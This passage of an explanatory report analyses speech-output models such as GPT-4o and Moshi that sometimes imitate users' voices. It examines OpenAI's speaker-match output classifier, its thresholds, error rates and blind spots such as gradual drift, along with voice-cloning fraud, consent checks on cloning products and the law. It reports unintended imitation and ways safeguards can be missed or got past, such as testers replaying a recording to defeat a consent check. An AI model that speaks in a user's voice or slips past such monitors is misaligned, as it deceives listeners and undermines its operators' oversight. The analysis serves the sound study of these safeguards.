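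Separating the decoder may improve the speech in other respects. Casanova and colleagues had VoiceChat's decoder read the text that PersonaPlex had generated in one set of test conversations, with the same timing. A speech recogniser's error rate fell from 5.0 to 2.4 per cent, and an automatic estimate of sound quality rose from 4.09 to 4.29. These measures assess how clear the speech is but not whether its tone suited what the user had just said, so the loss of expressiveness remains unmeasured.

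NVIDIA used different voices for the user and the assistant in VoiceChat's training conversations too. The choice matters less for keeping the assistant's voice in this design, because the first network produces no sound. It couldn't have learned to answer in the user's voice even if both sides had shared one.

### Disguising the user's voice

A developer could also keep a single end-to-end network but change the user's voice before the network receives it. Kuzmin and colleagues tried this with Moshi to protect users' privacy. A program called Stream-Voice-Anon converted the user's speech into a different voice in real time, and Moshi received only the converted speech. The equal error rate for recognising the speaker from Moshi's internal states rose from 6.4 to 36.9 per cent.

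The researchers didn't examine Moshi's output voice, but the method should also limit imitation of the user's voice. If Moshi imitated the voice it received, it would copy the disguised voice. The user would still hear the assistant's voice change to someone else's, but not to their own.

The disguise made Moshi worse at conversation. Its average response delay rose from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds, and it took its turn successfully 72 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent. A score for how closely its spoken answers matched the meaning of reference answers fell from 0.48 to 0.38. The disguise also weakened as Moshi received more of the user's speech. The disguise's privacy score, where 1 means that nobody can link the speech to the speaker, fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over ten turns.

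## Restricting output to preset voices and blocking the rest

OpenAI used post-training to keep GPT-4o to its assigned voice. It also limited the product to a short list of preset voices and built a separate program, an output classifier, to stop the audio if the model used any other voice.

### Why a fixed list makes checking possible

Under the preset rule, a user can choose among the listed voices but can't upload a recording and have the model speak like that.

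Allowing only preset voices makes checking much easier, because the program only has to determine whether the output matches the preset voice. It needs no information about the user or anyone else. If any voice were allowed, the program would have to identify each unfamiliar speaker and determine whether that person had agreed to the use of their voice. A list of forbidden voices would require a sample from everyone the model might imitate, including each new user.

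A preset also gives the program good audio for comparison, because the developer can record an actor for hours, in many moods and several languages. A zero-shot voice may come with only ten seconds of audio.

The program has to analyze the audio itself, unlike the moderation classifier that OpenAI ran on transcripts of GPT-4o's conversations to find harmful content.

OpenAI describes the check in two slightly different ways. It says the classifier detects a voice "different from our approved list", and also that the system blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. Under the first description, the model could switch from one preset to another without being detected. The second is probably accurate, because OpenAI counted samples of other preset voices among the deviations the classifier had to catch.

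### From a stretch of audio to a decision

OpenAI hasn't published the classifier's design. In a footnote, OpenAI calls it a "speaker match classifier", which suggests the standard method of comparing speaker embeddings. A check of that kind has five steps:

1. The software collects the most recent stretch of the model's speech, called the window.
2. An embedding network turns the window into a speaker embedding, w.
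3. The program computes the speaker similarity between w and a stored embedding of the preset, v.
4. If similarity(w, v) is below a threshold, τ, the program raises an alarm.
5. The service acts on the alarm. For GPT-4o, it blocked the output and ended the conversation.

The program then repeats this for the next window. It runs alongside the model and doesn't change what the model generates, so OpenAI could describe the remaining risk as minimal while admitting that the model still had the weakness.

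A high threshold τ catches small departures from the preset voice but also stops the model when it whispers or laughs in that voice. Lowering τ avoids those interruptions but lets through other voices that sound a bit like the preset.

Gradual drift is harder to catch than a sudden switch. In the earlier invented conversation, similarity to the assigned voice fell from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. A threshold of 0.70 would stop the fourth reply, but a threshold of 0.60 would pass all four. A program that compared each reply only with the previous one would do worse, because each change is small. A comparison with the fixed preset can detect the drift once those changes add up.

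### How long to wait before deciding

A short window gives a noisy score because one second of speech may contain only a few vowels. A longer window is more reliable, but more of the wrong voice can reach the user before the program has enough audio to compute a score.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that windows in the correct voice have an average similarity of 0.75 to the preset and the threshold is 0.55. With one-second windows, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and this falls with the square root of the window's length. The model speaks for five minutes in total, and the program checks one window after another without overlap:

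| Window | Standard deviation | False alarm in one window | At least one false alarm in the conversation | Wrong voice heard if the switch comes as a window starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.100 | 2.3% | 99.9% | 1 second |
| 2 seconds | 0.071 | 0.23% | 30% | 2 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.050 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 4 seconds |

The one-second check would wrongly end almost every conversation. It makes 300 decisions in five minutes with an error rate of 2.3 per cent, and a single false alarm ends the call.

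Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would give the one-second window the same false-alarm rate per decision as the four-second window. But a user whose voice averaged 0.35 similarity to the preset would then pass about half the time.

The last column also understates the delay when the voice switches halfway through a window. That window contains both voices and may pass. If it does, the alarm comes only at the end of the next window, and with four-second windows the user would hear six seconds of the wrong voice. Checking overlapping windows, such as the latest four seconds every half second, shortens the delay but adds more chances for a false alarm.

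A service could keep users from hearing any of the wrong voice by holding back each window of audio until the program had checked it, but this would delay the response. OpenAI gives GPT-4o's average response time as 320 milliseconds, so holding back two seconds of audio would make the wait about seven times as long. A turn-taking model can avoid some of this delay if it generates speech faster than the speech is played, because the program can then check audio that the user hasn't heard yet. OpenAI says that its classifier checked audio as the model generated it, but doesn't say how far ahead of playback it was.

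Full-duplex models have less time to check audio before playing it, because they have to react to what the user is doing at that moment. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI built GPT-Live to deliver every frame of audio on schedule, because any delay can become an audible pause. OpenAI moved other work off the audio path. A voice check would fit that design most easily if it ran in parallel with the audio and cut it off after a mismatch, so the user would hear some of the wrong voice.

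Uberti and Malkani also report that parts of ChatGPT's safety infrastructure still work on separate user and assistant turns. A server has to infer these turns from continuous, overlapping speech, and it finalises one only when somebody has held the floor for long enough. A brief "mm hmm" may never become a turn. The two engineers don't say whether the voice check relies on finalised turns. If it does, it would come late and could skip such sounds.

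### OpenAI's error rates for GPT-4o

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real deviations that set off an alarm:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed deviations)

OpenAI reported these figures in August 2024, measured "over a conversation":

| | Precision | Recall |
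|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

It also said that the system caught "100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice". The system voice is the preset for that conversation.

The deviations in the test came from three sources: samples of the other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and an assortment of human recordings. OpenAI doesn't say how many came from each source, and the mix matters a lot. The other presets are probably easy to tell from the one in use, since a company would want its presets to sound distinct. A randomly chosen person will usually sound quite unlike the preset too. The clips in which the model copied a voice from the prompt are closest to the failure OpenAI reported, but there may have been only a handful, since OpenAI described unintended imitation as rare.

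OpenAI doesn't mention gradual drift among the test cases. A classifier could detect every stranger's voice and every other preset, yet still fail to stop a slowly changing voice for minutes.

OpenAI also doesn't define "meaningful". It could mean a deviation that lasts long enough for people to notice, one that human listeners judged to be a different speaker, or one beyond a certain distance in speaker similarity. If the testers left out borderline clips, the 100 per cent figure applies only to clear cases. And if they had used the classifier's own score to decide which deviations were meaningful, a perfect result would have been guaranteed. There is no evidence that they did this, but the claim is hard to interpret without a definition. Reporting recall separately for different ranges of similarity and duration would have been more informative.

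### How many misses a perfect score allows

This example is illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of its test set. Suppose that the set contained 300 deviations and the classifier caught all of them. If its true miss rate were 1 per cent, the probability of catching all 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So a classifier that misses one deviation in 100 would get a perfect score about 5 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test rules out only miss rates above about 1 per cent. With 30 deviations, it would rule out only those above about 10 per cent.

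The same reasoning applies to each kind of deviation separately. If the model copied a voice from the prompt in only ten of the 300 clips, catching all ten would be compatible with missing up to 26 per cent of such clips.

Even the 1 per cent limit is reliable only if the deviations in the test resembled those in real calls. A short imitation on a noisy phone line may be harder to catch than a clean recording of another preset. If the forum users' accounts are accurate, the system missed the imitation in the Python case and blocked the one in Frederik's only after the imitated sentence.

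### How many alarms are false

In real use, when a user's call ends abruptly, the chance that the model had changed its voice could be far below the precision figure of 0.96.

For a second example, suppose the test set contained 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal conversations. With a recall of 1.0, the classifier flags all 1,000 deviations. If 96 per cent of its alarms are true, it raises 1,000 / 0.96 ≈ 1,042 alarms in total, of which 42 are false. It therefore raises false alarms in about 4.2 per cent of normal conversations.

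Now suppose that the same classifier monitors a million real conversations, and that the model's voice deviates in one out of every 10,000. The classifier catches all 100 deviations, but it also flags about 41,700 of the 999,900 normal conversations. The share of alarms that are right is

100 / (100 + 41,700) ≈ 0.24 per cent

Deviations made up half of the test but are very rare in use, so false alarms far outnumber true ones even though the classifier is no worse.

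In this example, ending every flagged conversation would make sense only if one missed deviation did more harm than about 417 wrongly ended calls. That might be reasonable for a convincing copy of somebody's voice, but it would cut off many users who were doing nothing wrong.

The false-alarm rate of 4.2 per cent isn't a finding about GPT-4o. It follows from the assumption that half of the test set consisted of deviations, and other mixes give very different answers:

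| Share of deviations in the test set | Normal conversations flagged, English | Normal conversations flagged, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% | 0.58% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 47.4% |

The classifier probably wrongly ended fewer than one English conversation in 24, because users would have complained loudly about a rate that high. But OpenAI has published neither the mix nor the rate, and users can't work out from precision alone how likely the service is to cut off a normal call.

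A slower second check on flagged audio would reduce false alarms. If it cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms in the example and none of the true ones, about 417 false alarms and 100 true ones would remain, so 19 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The gain would be smaller if both checks were wrong about the same audio, for instance if both scored the preset's laugh as a different voice.

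A service could also respond to an alarm by discarding the last few seconds of speech and generating them again in the preset voice, instead of ending the call. A false alarm would then cause a short pause for the user, and the developer could set a stricter threshold.

### Why users of other languages may be cut off more often

OpenAI acknowledged that its system might end more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. It treated this as a product quality problem and said it was working on it. OpenAI had used the red teamers' recordings to identify differences in how well the classifier worked across languages.

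A precision of 0.95 instead of 0.96 means about 26 per cent more false alarms for each true one, a larger difference than it appears from the published figures. This comparison assumes that both test sets had the same mix of normal conversations and deviations. It would change if the set in other languages had more normal conversations or fewer deviations.

The figure for other languages also combines roughly the 20 most widely spoken ones, and OpenAI warns that performance varies among them. An average can hide a serious problem in one language. For example, if 19 languages had a precision of 0.96 and the twentieth had 0.80, the simple average would be 0.952, which rounds to the published figure, even though one alarm in five would be false in the twentieth language. Performance could be worse in languages outside the sample, for which OpenAI gives no figures.

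OpenAI doesn't explain the cause, but several are plausible. An embedding network trained mostly on English may treat unfamiliar speech sounds as signs of a different speaker. The stored sample of the preset may be in English, so a reply in Vietnamese would differ from it in sounds as well as words. The model may also speak some languages with an accent the voice actor didn't have.

A small drop in similarity can cause many more false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the threshold is 0.65. In English the preset scores 0.80 on average, three standard deviations above the threshold, and 0.13 per cent of windows fall below it. In another language the preset averages 0.75, two standard deviations above, and 2.3 per cent of windows fall below, so false alarms are 17 times as common.

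A developer could store a sample of each preset voice in every supported language, or set a separate threshold for each language. Both would require enough test recordings in each language, and the languages with the worst problems may be those with the fewest recordings.

### Whether audio-language models could do the checking

An audio-language model takes in sound and text and answers questions about them in words. Such a model could in principle judge whether a speaker's voice stayed the same throughout a conversation, without anyone choosing a threshold.

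*SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of these models and six methods that use speaker embeddings. It used 606 dialogues from television shows and films, business meetings, synthetic conversations and studio recordings, each with five turns from one target speaker. Each dialogue had three versions: the original, one in which voice-conversion software had changed one of the five turns to a voice of the opposite gender, and one in which it had changed that turn to the voice of a similar-sounding speaker. People checked that they could hear the difference. The models received the five turns and a separate reference clip of the speaker.

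The researchers averaged the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent dialogues, so that a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [A(original) + ½ × (A(opposite gender) + A(similar voice))]

Here A is the percentage of dialogues of each kind that the model judged correctly. Some of the results were:

| | Originals passed | Opposite-gender voices caught | Similar voices caught | Balanced accuracy |
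|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4% | 45.5% | 12.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 72.9% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 52.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 50.2% |
| WavLM embeddings, compared with the reference clip | 79.3% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 55.9% |
| ECAPA-TDNN embeddings, compared with the reference clip | 8.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 51.8% |

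None of these would be reliable enough to decide when to end someone's call. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the audio-language models, wrongly flagged about a quarter of the consistent dialogues and missed most of the similar voices. Audio Flamingo 3 judged almost every dialogue consistent. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Most of the models did worse when Lee and colleagues added the other speakers' lines as text. GPT-4o-audio's detection of opposite-gender voices fell from 32.8 to 6.3 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 70.3 to 3.3 per cent. Most models judged the speaker consistent as long as the conversation made sense. This is a serious drawback for catching user-voice imitation, because the conversation may still make sense when a model speaks the user's next line in the user's voice.

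The reference clip, however, helped Gemini 2.5 Pro catch 71.6 per cent of the opposite-gender voices, compared with 38.4 per cent without it. Restricting output to preset voices guarantees that a suitable reference always exists.

The two embedding rows are the closest to the preset check because they compare each turn with a stored sample. Both used a threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, ECAPA-TDNN wrongly flagged 91.5 per cent of the consistent dialogues, while WavLM missed about two-thirds of the changed voices. When the researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, the best value varied substantially with the network and the method. A developer therefore can't copy a threshold from another system, and may need a new one after replacing the embedding network.

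ECAPA-TDNN did poorly partly because it made repeated decisions on each dialogue, as in the window example. The method flagged a dialogue if any of its five turns scored too low, and it passed only 8.5 per cent of the originals. If errors in the five turns were independent, that would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 39 per cent per turn, which is still poor.

But the same network did well when it had to choose between voices. Given three versions of a turn and the reference clip, it picked the original speaker 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The original was the only version that hadn't gone through voice-conversion software, which may have made it easier to pick. Even so, the result suggests that ECAPA-TDNN's embeddings contained the information needed to tell the voices apart, and that the fixed threshold discarded much of it.

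A program could also catch user-voice imitation by testing whether the output is closer to the preset voice or to the user's, which the service already has from the input. Kyutai's researchers made this comparison when they tested Moshi. The comparison wouldn't need an absolute threshold, but it would miss drift towards a third voice that remained closer to the preset than to the user's, so it could only supplement the ordinary check against the preset. The program would also have to compute a speaker embedding for every user, which could identify people, whereas the ordinary check needs no data about the user's voice.

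*SpeakerSleuth* also found that the three audio-language models best at picking the original speaker caught changed voices more often when the clips were longer. This supports the idea that judging a voice requires a long enough window of audio, but it doesn't show how many seconds an embedding network needs.

The benchmark covers only English and sudden changes that affect a whole turn, so it does not measure the language gap that OpenAI described or how well any method catches a voice that changes a little with each reply.

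### What OpenAI documents about newer models

OpenAI has published much less about voice checks since 2024. Its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which introduced GPT-Realtime-2 to outside developers in May, describes classifiers that can halt a session if it breaks OpenAI's rules on harmful content. It mentions no check on whose voice the model is using.

OpenAI has kept the preset rule for GPT-Live in ChatGPT. The product offers nine voices, and OpenAI says the product has "safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person's voice". The company doesn't say whether those safeguards include a classifier like GPT-4o's, refusals that the model learned in training, or both.

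OpenAI's safety document for GPT-Live describes checks on inputs and outputs during a conversation. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these measures apply when the model speaks in the wrong voice, and its published results include no precision or recall for a voice check. GPT-4o's figures can't be used instead, because a full-duplex model produces different kinds of sound and leaves less time to check them.

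The preset rule also no longer covers all of OpenAI's products, because the version of GPT-Live-1 offered to outside developers includes custom voices. A classifier could still compare the output with the voice assigned to each call, but every new voice would need its own reference samples and threshold tests. The quality of those samples would also be harder to control than that of a voice actor's studio recordings.

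When a model's weights are public, a separate classifier protects people only if whoever runs the model also runs the classifier. Moshi and PersonaPlex can work without one, so their users can count only on resistance to imitation that comes from the models' own training and design.

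## The risk of voice cloning, and who may choose the voice

Unintended imitation and deliberate cloning usually harm different people. When a model starts imitating a user's voice, the listener is normally that user, who knows they didn't say those words. A fraudster plays a cloned voice to someone else, and the fraud works only if that person believes the voice is real.

The harm from accidental voice imitation is hard to measure. Users who hear an assistant speak in their voice without their consent may stop trusting the service with their recordings. Most of the public evidence about how users react comes from a few forum posts.

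Accidental imitation could do more damage if someone else later relied on a recording of the call. Suppose a company's voice assistant asks a customer whether to renew a contract, and then generates the customer's next turn, "Yes, go ahead", in the customer's voice. If the recording puts both sides on one track, a clerk who plays it back will hear what sounds like the customer agreeing. This example is invented, but ChatGPT users have reported incidents in which the model both generated the user's turn and imitated the user's voice.

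### What deliberate cloning has been used for

Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, recounts the best-known corporate case. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after fraudsters posed as the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call. The worker had suspected a scam at first, but the people on the call looked and sounded right, so the faces may have mattered as much as the voices.

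Cloning can also make people appear to say things they never said. Before a Democratic primary in 2024, robocalls used a fake version of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. NBC Miami reports that the political consultant behind the calls received a $6 million fine.

A third use is to get past security checks that recognise customers by voice. BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in July 2025 that some banks still accepted a voiceprint for large transfers, although AI had "fully defeated that". He offered no test results, so this is an informed opinion.

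Replacing voice checks would be harder for some people. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) reports interviews with blind and low-vision people about proving their identity to government services. The interviews raise the worry that visual checks exclude these users, while the voice checks they can use may be the easiest for AI to fool.

### Why the accident doesn't prove the cloning risk

In the GPT-4o clip, the model copies a tester's voice from a short conversation. It could probably copy a victim's voice too, if a fraudster played a recording of the victim into the microphone. But the clip does not by itself prove that fraudsters could use ChatGPT in these ways.

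To exploit unintended imitation, a fraudster has to trigger it on demand, choose the words, and capture the audio before any safeguard ends the call. The published clip demonstrates none of this. If one mumbled message in 10,000 led to imitation and each attempt took ten seconds, a single success would take about 28 hours on average. Even then, the fraudster would get whatever words the model predicted, in the victim's voice, whereas commercial cloning products let the user type the words.

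The clip better supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o could copy voices and that training and safeguards limited this ability. Anyone who found a reliable way around them would have a voice-cloning tool. OpenAI recognised this risk separately from the accidents, listing impersonation fraud and the spread of false information as dangers in adversarial situations and comparing them to those of Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser.

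A model that never imitates anyone by accident may still be unsafe. PersonaPlex uses whatever voice its operator supplies in a voice prompt, so a fraudster could use it to clone someone's voice.

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

The most direct evidence of how easily outsiders can clone a voice is a test whose results Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published in March 2025. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee (IT Brew, 2025).

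NBC Miami lists what each product required and what a custom voice cost:

| Product | Evidence of consent | Cost of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box | Free |
| Resemble AI | A recording made live | $1 |
| Descript | A recording of a set consent statement | Free |

Resemble AI's requirement was meant to stop people from uploading a clip they had found online, but the testers got past it by playing a recording from a computer. NBC counted five products with weak safeguards, while Consumer Reports counted four. The counts differ because Resemble AI had a technical check, but it didn't work very well.

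The test measured access to cloning, so one employee's voice was enough. The employee presumably had no objection, but a company that relies on a ticked box to confirm consent couldn't have known that. The test didn't measure how often customers clone people's voices without permission, or how many of those clones would fool a relative.

Descript's safeguard was the strongest, but a fraudster could clone the victim's voice with one of the other products and have the clone read Descript's consent statement. No single company can fix this weakness. A spoken statement protects people only as well as the company can tell real speech from synthetic speech.

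ElevenLabs responded by pointing to its existing safeguards. Biometric Update reports that these include a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The system could stop another imitation of Biden, but it doesn't protect a private person from a clone of their daughter's voice made from videos she posted online.

Speechify's checks may not have improved much since. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for regulators in July, describes a prompt that asks users to read a script aloud before cloning a voice. It alleges that the product accepts any words, and that users can skip the step by uploading a file. The testers say they cloned Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message from the 2024 robocalls. The complaint gives only one side's case, but a regulator could check these claims quickly.

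### How many people would go along with an AI caller

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested whether people believe such calls. They surveyed 4,100 American adults and interviewed 12 more people in depth. Each survey participant judged one recording or transcript, in one of 37 conditions. The scam scenarios ranged from a fake card company to a sister in distress, and the callers were AI voice models or humans.

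Overall, 16.5 per cent said they would or might comply. The figure reached 36.1 per cent for the sister in distress, whose voice the researchers had cloned with ElevenLabs.

Participants only said what they would be willing to do after hearing a recording of someone else's call, and nobody lost any money. Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) reports that only 6.5 per cent of people in the sister scenario answered "yes", and the rest of the 36.1 per cent were unsure. If the 37 groups were about equal in size, each had around 111 people, so about seven people in that group answered "yes". A scammer can still keep talking to someone who is unsure, so those answers also indicate some risk.

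The study may also understate the danger of a good clone. The cloned voice belonged to a researcher the participants didn't know, so it couldn't affect them the way a real sister's voice would. But the researchers edited out the models' refusals, disclaimers and turn-taking beeps, which would make some of these systems less convincing on a real call.

A human voice asking for a donation got 32.6 per cent, close to the cloned sister's result. With groups of about 111, a figure near 36 per cent has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The two scams also used different stories, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a cloned voice from the effect of an emotional request.

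Heiding and colleagues found that the caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance. Each extra point on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of complying by 2.58. Starting from the overall rate of 16.5 per cent, one point would raise compliance to about 34 per cent:

0.165 / 0.835 = 0.198

0.198 × 2.58 = 0.510, and 0.510 / 1.510 ≈ 34 per cent

How human the voice sounded had no independent effect on willingness to comply once the analysis accounted for the other ratings. But a natural voice may make a caller seem more persuasive and trustworthy, and holding those ratings constant removes that part of the voice's effect. The ratings also came from the same people who stated their willingness, and someone inclined to comply will probably rate the caller as persuasive. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that the script is what persuades people.

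Participants were poor at telling AI callers from human ones. They correctly labelled 70.3 per cent of the AI voices, but mistook human callers for machines about two-thirds of the time. The average of the two accuracy rates is about 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People had become suspicious of all callers, which is a problem for banks that need to phone customers.

The researchers argue that the main danger is cheap automation. They estimated that a human scammer on American wages loses $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make between $1 and $3. Help Net Security objects that real scam centres don't pay the $34.55 an hour assumed in the study. The study's own figures support this objection, because if wages are the main difference, a human operation would break even at a wage of about $7.55 an hour. Centres that pay less than that would already be profitable,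 so AI would improve their business rather than make it possible.

### How much cloning contributes to actual losses

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to federal figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America. The total for 2023 was nearly $3 billion, according to Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025). But both totals include scams that didn't use AI, so the rise can't be attributed to cloning.

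Arshad reports that 12 per cent of the scams recorded in a Gallup survey involved AI or a deepfake. That category includes more than cloned voices, and the figure could be too low or too high, because some victims won't notice a fake and others will mistake a human impersonator for AI.

The same difficulty affects individual cases. In May 2026, a caller told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter sobbing. She wired $5,400 to Mexico over five hours before learning that her daughter was at work. She is sure the voice was her daughter's, and it may well have been a clone. But such scams are older than voice cloning, and a panicked voice on the phone is hard to identify.

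A man did nearly all the talking. The supposed clone only had to cry for a few seconds, so a recording would have been enough. A speech-output model with a cloned voice could answer the mother's questions, but it still wouldn't have the family's code word, a precaution that Arshad's article recommends and that one interviewee's family in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* had already adopted.

### Presets, consent and open models

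A developer can limit users to preset voices, allow other voices with proof of consent, or release a model that accepts any voice prompt.

OpenAI limits ChatGPT to preset voices, which blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones. Someone losing their speech to illness might want an assistant that speaks for them in their old voice, and a performer might want to license their own.

OpenAI now offers outside developers two ways to create custom voices. According to its documentation as of October 2026, any API customer can create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch. This requires neither a recording nor anyone's consent. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person or fictional character.

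The other route copies a real voice from a recording of up to 60 seconds, and the checks are much stricter:

- Only eligible customers have access, and they have to go through OpenAI's sales team.
- The speaker must record a fixed consent statement in one of 16 languages. Any departure from the script causes the request to fail.
- The sample must contain at least five seconds of speech, and the system rejects it if the speaker doesn't match the consent recording.
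- Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

Checking that the two recordings match is better than relying on a checkbox, but it doesn't solve the problem Descript had. If a fraudster cloned a victim's voice elsewhere and used the clone for both recordings, the recordings would match. OpenAI doesn't mention a test for synthetic speech in its documentation. Limiting access to vetted customers may protect people better than the consent statement does, because an anonymous scammer would first need the sales team's approval.

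Other large providers have similar rules. Microsoft includes a consent recording in the set-up for its personal voice service. When Google introduced Instant Custom Voice for cloud customers in 2025, it required a spoken consent statement and limited access to approved customers.

Whoever runs an open model can choose its voice. NVIDIA published PersonaPlex's weights, and the model cannot detect whether the person in the voice prompt agreed to be imitated. Voila, a family of open voice models from 2025, is advertised as having over a million ready-made voices and creating new ones from as little as ten seconds of audio. Fraudsters can ignore a licence that forbids impersonation.

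The best argument for open release is that it changes little for a fraudster who can already clone a voice for a dollar. Open release also lets outsiders study the failures discussed here, as Kim and colleagues did with their ten-minute conversations, and lets people keep recordings of their voices on their own machines. The argument about fraudsters is strong for single clips but weaker for live calls, because an open full-duplex model gives a scammer a cloned voice that can hold a conversation, with no company able to close the scammer's account.

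### The dispute over the Sky voice

Even a preset voice made with a consenting actor can lead to a complaint. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, many listeners thought its Sky voice resembled that of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said that in September 2023 Sam Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT and she had declined, and that OpenAI had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration.

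OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice but denied copying Scarlett Johansson's. It said it had cast another professional actress before contacting Johansson, and that the actress was using her natural speaking voice. If so, the actress had every right to sell her voice, and banning it would have punished her for sounding like someone more famous.

A voice classifier wouldn't have helped, because the output matched the preset. To catch the resemblance, OpenAI would have had to compare the preset with famous voices before release and decide how much similarity was too much.

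Voices made from descriptions could cause the same kind of dispute on a larger scale. A customer can describe an actor's pitch, accent and rasp without naming the actor, and the result might sound similar to the actor's voice. OpenAI warns that the voices aren't guaranteed to be unique.

Intent matters a great deal in such disputes under American law. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court found that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Altman's approaches to Johansson would have been evidence of intent to imitate her, while a casting decision made before them would have been evidence against it. The *Midler* ruling doesn't help an ordinary user whose voice a model copies by accident, since the user isn't famous and nobody intended the imitation.

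### Whether the law covers unintended imitation

Newer laws against voice cloning also emphasise knowledge or intent. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. But it targets people who publish a voice knowing that its owner hasn't authorised this, and tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying. Pennsylvania's and Washington's criminal laws on digital forgery require an intent to defraud or otherwise harm someone. The Consumer Federation of America invokes all three states' laws against Speechify. These laws fit a cloning product far better than a voice assistant that accidentally imitates a user for a few seconds in a private conversation.

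Consumer protection law is a more plausible route. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and a company can break it without meaning to. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Users can't do much to avoid unintended imitation, but a moment of alarm at hearing it is probably not a substantial injury.

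Deception might be easier to argue. If GPT-Live often imitated users despite the safeguards OpenAI advertises, a regulator could say the company had misled people. The case would be much weaker if the imitation were rare.

In the United States, the rules on robocalls apply to AI voices regardless of whom they sound like. NBC Miami reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in robocalls after the fake Biden calls. In practice, the ban covers calls to people who haven't consented to them. An accidental change of voice during a permitted call wouldn't obviously break that rule. On fraud more generally, Consumer Reports was still urging the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 to finalise a rule against impersonating individuals.

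Biometric laws regulate the collection of data about a voice more than the sounds a model makes. Illinois requires companies to get a person's written permission before collecting their voiceprint, and the European Union's data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. It is unclear whether a speech-output model collects a voiceprint just by processing a user's speech. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and correct refusals in its test rose from 83 to 98 per cent, but this training affects how the model uses voice information, not whether it collects a voiceprint.

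Checking the output against the user's own voice could create a clearer legal problem than the imitation itself. The check requires a speaker embedding, which looks much more like a voiceprint than the audio tokens in the model's context do, so the service might need each user's permission first.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a way that machines can detect. Under the original timetable, this duty was to apply from August 2026. It covers everything a speech-output model says, whether or not it uses the intended voice. Providers may struggle to meet it reliably, because Défossez and colleagues found that an audio watermark they tried on Moshi's speech did not survive re-encoding.

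The act also requires those who deploy a system to disclose deepfakes, which include audio that resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic. A user who hears their own voice saying something they never said is unlikely to be deceived, but a clerk who listens to the recording later could be.
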